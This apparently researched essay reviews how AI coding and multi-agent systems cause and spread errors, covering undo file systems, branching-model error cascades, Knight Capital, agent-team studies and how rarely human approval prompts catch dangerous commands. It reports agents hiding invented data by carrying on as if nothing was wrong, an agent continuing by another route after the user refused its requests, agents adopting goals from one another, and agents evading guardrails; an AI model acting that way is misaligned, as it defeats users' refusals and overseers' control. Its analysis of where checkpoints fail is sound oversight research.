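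Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps the means of undoing changes out of the agent's control. The agent appears to edit and delete files as usual, but the real files change only if the user accepts the edits. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state by itself.

The researchers tested this on 11 routine jobs in which a command secretly deleted or overwrote files. In some, the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script, but in three, the command was a compiled program whose source code wasn't available. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten of the jobs and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. For instance, when a code-checking tool deleted two files, the agent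 judged this odd and went back to the previous snapshot.

In the other three, the agent saw the changes and considered them a normal part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent accepted as normal for a program that deploys software. The real files were intact in all 11 jobs because YoloFS was still holding the changes back. But a program stood in for the user, so the test doesn't show how many people would have rejected the three changes the agent accepted. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test on the code of the Linux operating system, a single session produced changes to more than 100,000 files, too many to review one by one.

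Claude Code succeeded about as often on the 112 file tasks with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and it needed the user's attention less often (0.4 times per task instead of 0.9). Undo can therefore reduce the worst case without blocking much useful work, which a stricter limit on permissions often can't do. But YoloFS covers only files on the user's own machine. It could not have held back the PocketOS deletion, which happened on Railway's servers and needed an undo there.

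An undo option that expires also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. Suppose deleted orders cost $500 to restore within 48 hours and $500,000 after that. If the shop notices in time in 99 cases out of 100, the expected cost of a deletion falls from $500,000 to about $5,500. Of that, $5,000 comes from the one case noticed too late, which still costs the full $500,000.

A file that the agent has quietly filled with invented data is easier to overlook than a missing database. In the public reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out only later. Backups that go back months protect against harm discovered late better than a two-day delay does.

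Undo can't help once information has reached an outsider, such as a customer who has read an email or a thief who has read a password. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but limits on permissions still matter for those calls, even with perfect backups. YoloFS handles them separately by asking the user, by default, before a command reads the user's home directory, where programs often keep login keys. If nobody answers, it refuses.

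## When does one error set off others?

So far, most losses have come from one mistake at a time. But suppose the agent fixing the discount code writes in the project notes that the shop rounds prices down, when it actually rounds them to the nearest cent. A second agent reads the notes and calculates refunds the same way, and a third uses those refunds to prepare the tax return. One error has now caused two more, which can't happen if errors are independent. (Something similar happens within a single run when an agent copies its own earlier mistakes.)

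### A model with a true threshold

Suppose each error causes m further errors on average. The first error causes m more, those cause m² between them, those cause m³, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

That comes to 2 errors at m = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. Errors then tend to multiply until something outside the process stops them, such as a person switching off the agents or a lack of correct files left to spoil. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they ask whether each infected person infects more than one other.

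A gradual increase in autonomy can push m past 1. If each uncorrected error has a 2% chance per step of causing another and lasts a fixed number of steps before a checkpoint catches it, then m is 0.02 times that number of steps.

| Steps before a checkpoint catches an error | m | Expected total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 | No finite limit |

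Going from 25 steps to 40 adds three errors on average, but going from 45 to 49 adds 40 errors. This happens even though the agent is no more likely to make a new mistake on any given step in a 49-step run than in a 25-step run.

Checks can also keep the expected total finite when m is above 1. If they stop a share q of errors before those errors spread, each error causes m(1 − q) others on average, and the total stays finite as long as this number is below 1. At m = 1.5, q must exceed one third. Raising q from 30% to 40% then reduces the expected total from infinite to 10, but raising it from 80% to 90% reduces it only from 1.4 to 1.2. The same improvement to a check can therefore prevent far more errors near the threshold than when the check already stops most errors.

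Even above the threshold, many cascades die out by themselves. If the number of new errors per error follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events, 42% die out at m = 1.5 and 82% at m = 1.1. A developer whose agents have an m of 1.1 would have a 38% chance of seeing five errors in a row die out, and could conclude that errors don't spread.

### Networks and tight coupling

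The branching model treats all errors alike, but an error's consequences depend on who relies on the work. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied networks in which each member changes its state once a large enough share of its neighbors have changed theirs. In these networks, a small shock usually does little but occasionally spreads almost everywhere.

Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* explains that large cascades need an intermediate number of connections. When members have fewer than about one connection each, the network splits into separate pieces and a cascade cannot spread far. When they have very many, each member has so many unchanged neighbors that it resists changing. Suppose an agent adopts a pricing rule once a quarter of the agents it hears from use that rule. If it hears from three agents, one mistaken agent is enough to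 mislead it, but if it hears from ten, three must be mistaken. Extra connections can therefore protect an agent that weighs several sources, but they only increase the danger for an agent that believes any single message.

How fast an error spreads also matters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part quickly affects the next and leaves people little time to step in. Critics object that both properties are hard to measure. Perrow used his own judgment to place industries on a chart, and analysts may be inclined to call a system tightly coupled only after it has failed.

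Researchers can count part of the coupling, at least in software projects. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, examined 33,105 sets of changes that coding agents had submitted to 2,731 public projects. Two changes are linked if they were open at the same time and edited the same file. In Russo's hypothetical example, one agent rewrites a billing function and wrongly leaves out the last day of each period. A second agent's test then fails against the faulty function, so that agent makes its own code leave out the last day too. Undoing the first change no longer fixes the project, because the error is now in two places.

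In this model, m is the chance that a fault crosses a link, times the average number of further links from the change it reaches. That average can be far larger than the number of links a typical change has, because a fault that follows links tends to reach the changes with the most links. Across all the projects combined, a randomly chosen change had an average of 2.6 links, while a change reached by following a link had an average of about 108 besides the one followed.

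Most projects were in no danger, since 1,972 had no overlapping changes. But 13 busy projects, which contained 42.5% of all the changes, would reach m = 1 even if faults crossed fewer than one link in 20. These thresholds assume that links are otherwise random. They are also based on overlaps accumulated over seven months, though no project ever had more than 139 changes open at once. Russo had no data on how often faults cross a link, so it is unknown whether any of the 13 is above its threshold.

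### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The case shows how quickly automated actions can do damage when nothing stops them, though no AI was involved. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

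Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so on the missed server, orders meant for the new code started the old function instead. Power Peg was supposed to stop when an order had been filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted filled shares and hadn't retested the rest. The server kept buying and selling after orders had been filled.

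In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading, although the SEC order doesn't give losses minute by minute.

Most of this growth came from the server repeating the same mistake, about 19,000 times per customer order on average, rather than from one faulty trade causing the next, as in the branching model. Such repetition would make the number of trades grow roughly in proportion to time. The clearest case of one error causing another was the attempted repair. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, that could have made the problem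 up to eight times as bad.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the "Power Peg disabled" error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which the trades would have passed in about a second at their average pace. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and Knight relied on a person to notice the growing position on a screen. Knight eventually stopped the orders itself, though the SEC doesn't explain how. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the SEC's first enforcement of its rule on such controls (SEC, 2013).

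An automatic stop at $2 million would have worked regardless of what caused the error or how fast it was growing, but a human review every half hour would have come much too late.

### Do errors spread through teams of agents?

*OrchestraBench* (2026) tested this directly by planting one error in the first stage of chains of three to seven stages run by Claude models. Three kinds of error, such as acting too early, corrupted every later stage. An unclear instruction did less damage because the models sometimes recovered. It corrupted an average of 0.7 later stages in the shortest chain and 3.7 in the longest. A failed tool call didn't spread because the model did the calculation without the tool. Each stage in a chain hands its work to only one other, so m can't exceed 1 and the damage can grow at most in proportion to the chain's length.

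Later agents may be poor at catching earlier agents' mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

When agents can also reply to one another, a false claim can circulate. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams of agents built with widely used software and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They fitted a model that depends mainly on the chance per round that an agent picks up the claim from another agent that believes it, and the chance per round that a believer drops it. In the model, the claim spreads at first if the chance of picking it up, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds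 the chance of dropping it.

The fitted chance of picking up the false claim was between 37% and 92%, depending on how the team was organized, and the chance of dropping it was never above 2.5%. In teams where agents talked to each other without a leader, 98% of agents ended up relying on the claim. These teams were far above the threshold. However, software that traced claims to their origin and intervened kept the false claim from taking over in at least 89% of runs. These were also laboratory teams discussing a planted claim, and agents that can run tests may drop false claims more readily.

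In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, giving each the same computing budget. They report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently, and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of errors. In the independent teams, one member's error couldn't have caused another's, because members never communicated and a program merely joined their answers together.

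Results differed much less. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, and centrally coordinated teams did about as well as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, their measure of error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. The type of task mattered more. Central coordination raised scores on financial analysis by 81%, while all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent at planning in the game Minecraft.

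Communication between agents introduced some new errors. Coordination failures, such as misunderstandings, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a central coordinator, 3.2% when agents debated as equals, and 12.4% in teams that combined both arrangements. So more channels between agents don't necessarily make a team safer, even if some of those channels are for checking.

### Problems that nobody owns

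A team can also do more harm because nobody stops an error that a single agent would have stopped. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager split it among eight coders who couldn't message each other. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the results show which goal the agents favored.

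With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's gap on one task doesn't reliably predict its gap on another.

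Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did each of these less often than Mythos Preview did alone. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged across models, and how much of that advantage remained after accounting for the three behaviors.

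| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with one coder in charge of safety | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The written specification hardly changed these behaviors and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. The explanation was weaker on the news task, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. All the models tested were Claude models.

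In the branching model, diffusion of responsibility lowers q, the share of errors that checks stop. At m = 1.5, a fall in q from 50% to 30% would raise the expected total number of errors from four to infinity. The sepsis experiment doesn't show that this happened, because it measured the finished programs and didn't track errors from one agent to the next.

Agents that serve different people have the further problem that they don't share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator serving everyone. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings where users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.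 As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

In another setting, agents placed group food orders and made bookings. In at least 94% of cases, one user's particular request was sent to the agent that finalized the order, but that agent had the message in its context when finalizing only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order hardly helped here, although a team lead had greatly improved the use of the computing budget. These results measure group performance, and Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that agents' interference with each other's choices caused the poor results.

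### Has anyone measured m for deployed agents?

No published study appears to have measured how many further errors an average error causes. Xie and colleagues come closest, but their rates are from laboratory teams and a planted claim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers evidence that agents in larger systems can lead each other astray. It lists agents adopting goals from one another among four patterns of misbehavior that contributed to a security incident in July 2026. But one incident isn't enough to estimate the average.

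To measure m, a company would have to sample errors and trace each one to the errors it directly caused. Ordinary logs make this difficult, because they record what each agent did but rarely why. Two agents may also make the same mistake because they read the same faulty file. This looks like one agent's error causing the other's, but it stops as soon as someone corrects the file.

The estimate would also have to be precise. If m is about 0.9 and the number of new errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, the company would need to trace around 350 errors to estimate m to within 0.1 (at 95% confidence). Even then, m could be anywhere from 0.8, where one error leads to a total of five on average, to 1, where the average total is infinite.

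## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch the dangerous ones?

A check keeps an agent's errors from multiplying only if it stops enough of them. The usual check has been an approval prompt. Estimates of its catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that people refuse when prompted, range from about one in seven to more than half.

### One dangerous command per session

The lowest of these estimates comes from an experiment Anthropic ran before making its automated check, auto mode, the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text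 changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that it allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring a tester's approval on top of the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%).

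Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start.

The sample is large enough that chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. It is less certain that the testers behaved like developers at work. They weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and a sensible person might approve a deletion in a throwaway environment. But people who know someone is evaluating them tend to take more care. Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The company was also launching the product it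 tested. Willison accepts that people can't keep approving actions carefully, but points out that the automated check still lets 11% through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them. A developer who reads every prompt may catch far more than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in an earlier article it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who manually approves every action with care.

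### What approval rates can't show

Most permission requests from agents are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have interrupted the user for approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer refused seven of the 720. If it judged them correctly, a fully attentive person would have approved 99%. Claude Code users approve a smaller share of their permission prompts, 97%, though Anthropic takes that rate as a sign that many of them click without reading.

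Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous prompt and nothing else approves 99.0% of prompts, and one who refuses only 14% of the dangerous prompts and nothing else approves 99.9%. The excellent reviewer's approval rate is less than a percentage point below the poor one's, and refusals for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong file name, could easily hide that difference.

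Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but that doesn't mean they catch the dangerous ones. A developer may reject a safe plan for fixing the discount code because another approach would be simpler.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Under the automated check, the figure was 2.4%, and there was a gap at every level of severity.

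These figures come from actual work, unlike the experiment's, but users chose between the two modes, and those who chose the automated check may have been doing different jobs. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. There would be 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the automated check, so the automated check would look much safer in the reported figures even though it had slightly more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session, or how well the model's grades matched human ones.

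### A study in which people refused more than half

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before the data came in. The participants, 113 US adults who did not work in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven overreached by going beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

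Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others saw only the ten actions a model picked, which included all seven overreaching ones. The rest set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared |
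|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

After adjustment, the rules participants wrote blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's selection, though that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did badly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under these rules, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

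It isn't clear why these participants approved more. Comparing approval rates across groups was exploratory, and people who wrote rules saw prompts only for actions that their rules hadn't settled. Yan also added participants to that group later without random assignment, but excluding these later participants made the gap slightly larger.

People who approved each action were selective, letting through 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. Approval of overreaching actions ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was traveling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Many people probably noticed that nobody had asked for the call but thought it was a good idea. Some of the 40% therefore reflects differences of opinion about what an assistant should do, and people may have missed less than 40% of the real dangers.

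Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used requests that plainly broke the user's instructions. In one, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests when an ordinary prompt briefly described the action, and 24% when the prompt quoted the user's instruction and explained what the action would do in light of earlier steps.

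With the better prompts, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving people more facts, since a plain log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. The remaining difference between the log and the explanation could be chance. The study was small and not preregistered.

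### Why the catch rates differ so much

No study has varied the conditions of these experiments one at a time, so any explanation of the gap between the 14% and 60% refusal rates is partly guesswork. Fatigue can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, while Yan's participants refused 60% of overreaching actions over a full run of 18 prompts.

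The rarity of dangerous actions probably matters more. Seven of Yan's 18 actions overreached and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe, but Anthropic planted a single dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones. Psychologists see a similar effect when people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. Real approval prompts are closer to the rare case. So are airport baggage checks and cancer screening, where targets appear well under 1% of the time, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

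But Wolfe's participants still caught 70% of the rare targets, so rarity would have to affect approval prompts much more strongly to explain a 14% catch rate on its own. Yan's results also don't suggest that people catch more bad requests when those make up a higher share of the prompts. When the model removed eight harmless actions, seven of the remaining ten prompts showed an overreaching action, yet people approved slightly more of the overreaching actions.

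The participants also had different tasks. Yan's participants and those of Hossain and colleagues only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to code and were interrupted by the prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to complete with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception.

Finally, Yan described every action in plain language, while coding agents show commands, which can be as uninformative as the prompts in some reports Zhong and colleagues collected. This difference matters less if the commands in Anthropic's experiment were as clearly dangerous as the company says. The most likely main causes of the gap between the two results are therefore the competing task and the rarity of danger, both of which are normal when developers work. Yan's 60% may be closer to what people can do when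 they concentrate, and Anthropic's 13.6% to what they do when they are busy.

### What developers report

Developers say they are more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permissions, for which they could choose more than one answer.

| Response | Share |
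|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully and recognized the danger, the catch rate would have been well above 13.6%. The survey's volunteers are a different group, and they may care more about permissions than most developers do. People also tend to overstate their diligence, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Several interviewees said they paid less attention inside a controlled environment, so Anthropic's testers might have refused more on their own machines.

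Careful reading may also not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills check finished code from an agent. In some tasks the code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal, and participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers' confidence in their checks is therefore a poor guide to whether the checks worked.

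Participants' attention also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty, but the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty.

Showing people more information doesn't reliably make their judgments more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new display of an agent's requirements and assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

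An agent can respond to a refusal by trying another approach. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If an agent can reach the same result another way, the catch rate overstates how much harm approval prompts prevent.

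### Warnings that people stop reading

People worried about approval fatigue before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that few phone users read or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app, and that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. The same research shows that a warning's design makes a large difference to how people respond.

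Hospitals have more detailed records of how people respond to warnings, because prescribing software logs what doctors do with each alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (92.2%) in 2020. This figure can be misread in the same way as Claude Code's 97%. The most common reason for an override, at 33%, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some doctors may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click, but many had evidently read the alert.

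Overriding can still become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after many false alerts, clinicians may overlook the true ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways this could happen. In overload, people have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. In desensitization, they see the same alert again and again. A developer approving an agent's actions could be overloaded by assessing forty different commands in an afternoon, or desensitized by forty requests to run the same tests.

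Stronger alerts seem to be much more effective. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0% (517 of 52,146). The hospital used different levels for different kinds of problem, so the alerts people ignored may also have been the least important.

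People can keep acting on alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts overall, and between 60% and 66% in every year from 2020 to 2024. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. Most overrides had an apparent reason, which was that the patient already had a record of taking such a drug. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients, but only 37 of the other 949 alerts (4%). The alerts were specific to the patient, which may be why clinicians kept reading them.

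### How a weak checkpoint changes the curve

Suppose the agent working on the shop would cause $1,000 of expected harm a year without any checkpoints. If every dangerous action does the same harm, a checkpoint with catch rate c leaves $1,000 × (1 − c). Removing the checkpoint multiplies the remaining harm by 1/(1 − c).

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Harm left with the checkpoint | Effect of removing it |
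|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $950 | × 1.05 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | $864 | × 1.16 |
| 60% | Yan's participants who approved each action | $400 | × 2.5 |
| 89% | Anthropic's automated check | $110 | × 9.1 |

The same increase in autonomy can raise harm by very different amounts, depending on how many dangerous actions the removed check was catching. If a developer was catching 5% of them, turning off all the prompts raises harm by only about 5%, whereas turning off a check that catches 89% multiplies harm by nine. A graph of harm against the number of prompts could therefore be nearly flat for one developer and change abruptly for another.

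The calculation underestimates how much harm prompts prevent if people are better at catching the worst actions. Suppose deletions of the order database account for $900 of the $1,000 in harm, and the developer catches half of those deletions but only 5% of everything else. The prompts then prevent $455 of harm, even if such deletions are so rare that the overall catch rate is barely above 5%. Developers say they check deletion requests more carefully, but Anthropic's testers approved most commands that should have alarmed them.

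Adding prompts can also make the existing ones less useful. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, and the developer catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those in later prompts. If every action needs approval and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the developer catches 11% of them. If only the 20 riskiest actions need approval, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the developer catches 15% of all dangerous actions, even though 10% are never checked.

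*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% through. Harm therefore falls at first as the developer removes prompts, then rises once too many dangerous actions go unreviewed. Turan acknowledges that this shape follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and no one has yet measured how quickly real reviewers of agents tire. Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18, so any benefit from fewer prompts may appear only in longer sessions.

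People can also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python or a similar program, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. For the commands a rule covers, the catch rate falls to zero in one step, though this makes little difference if the developer had already stopped reading the prompts.

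Reviewer fatigue matters much more when errors are close to the point where they multiply without limit. If each error would cause 1.1 others without any checks, a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 17% to 5% would push a company's agents past that point, even if no agent gained permissions or made mistakes more often.

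## Is partial autonomy safer than full autonomy?

If busy people catch as few dangerous actions as Anthropic's testers did, an agent with a supervisor may be nearly as dangerous as one without. Some researchers nevertheless want a firm rule that a person always keeps some control.

### The argument for a ban

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that risks to people increase as users hand over control. They argue that some of these risks are severe, up to loss of life, and that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Since they find no clear benefit in giving up control completely, they conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

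To support the first premise, they collected what companies, researchers and journalists had written about agents and sorted it under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. For nine of the values, they judged that risk rises with autonomy. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, they saw both new risks and new benefits. They did not judge whether these changes are linear or happen at thresholds.

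The severe risks mostly involve safety. Steps that look harmless individually can combine into something harmful, and an agent might design a process that gets around a guardrail. If that guardrail protects a surgical patient or controls a missile system, people could die. One harm can also lead to others. An attacker who hijacks an agent to steal confidential information can use that information to damage the victim's finances and choose more targets.

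If risk rose steadily with autonomy, that would count against every increase, so banning only full autonomy makes sense only if something changes at the top of the scale. Mitchell and colleagues place such a threshold at the fifth and highest level of their scale, where a model writes and runs new code. At the four lower levels, the model has no influence on what a program does, chooses between paths, chooses tools, or controls a whole series of steps. Developers still control what code the agent can use at these levels, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches that its developers never foresaw.

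Coding agents already write and run new code every day. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", so a sandbox might keep an agent short of full autonomy. Their placement of an agent that writes a script and then asks a developer before running it is less clear. Judged by what the model does, it belongs at the top of their scale, but a person still decides whether the script runs. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their scale on the user's role. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit also fits poorly with their own analysis, in which agents can offer more assistance at every level.

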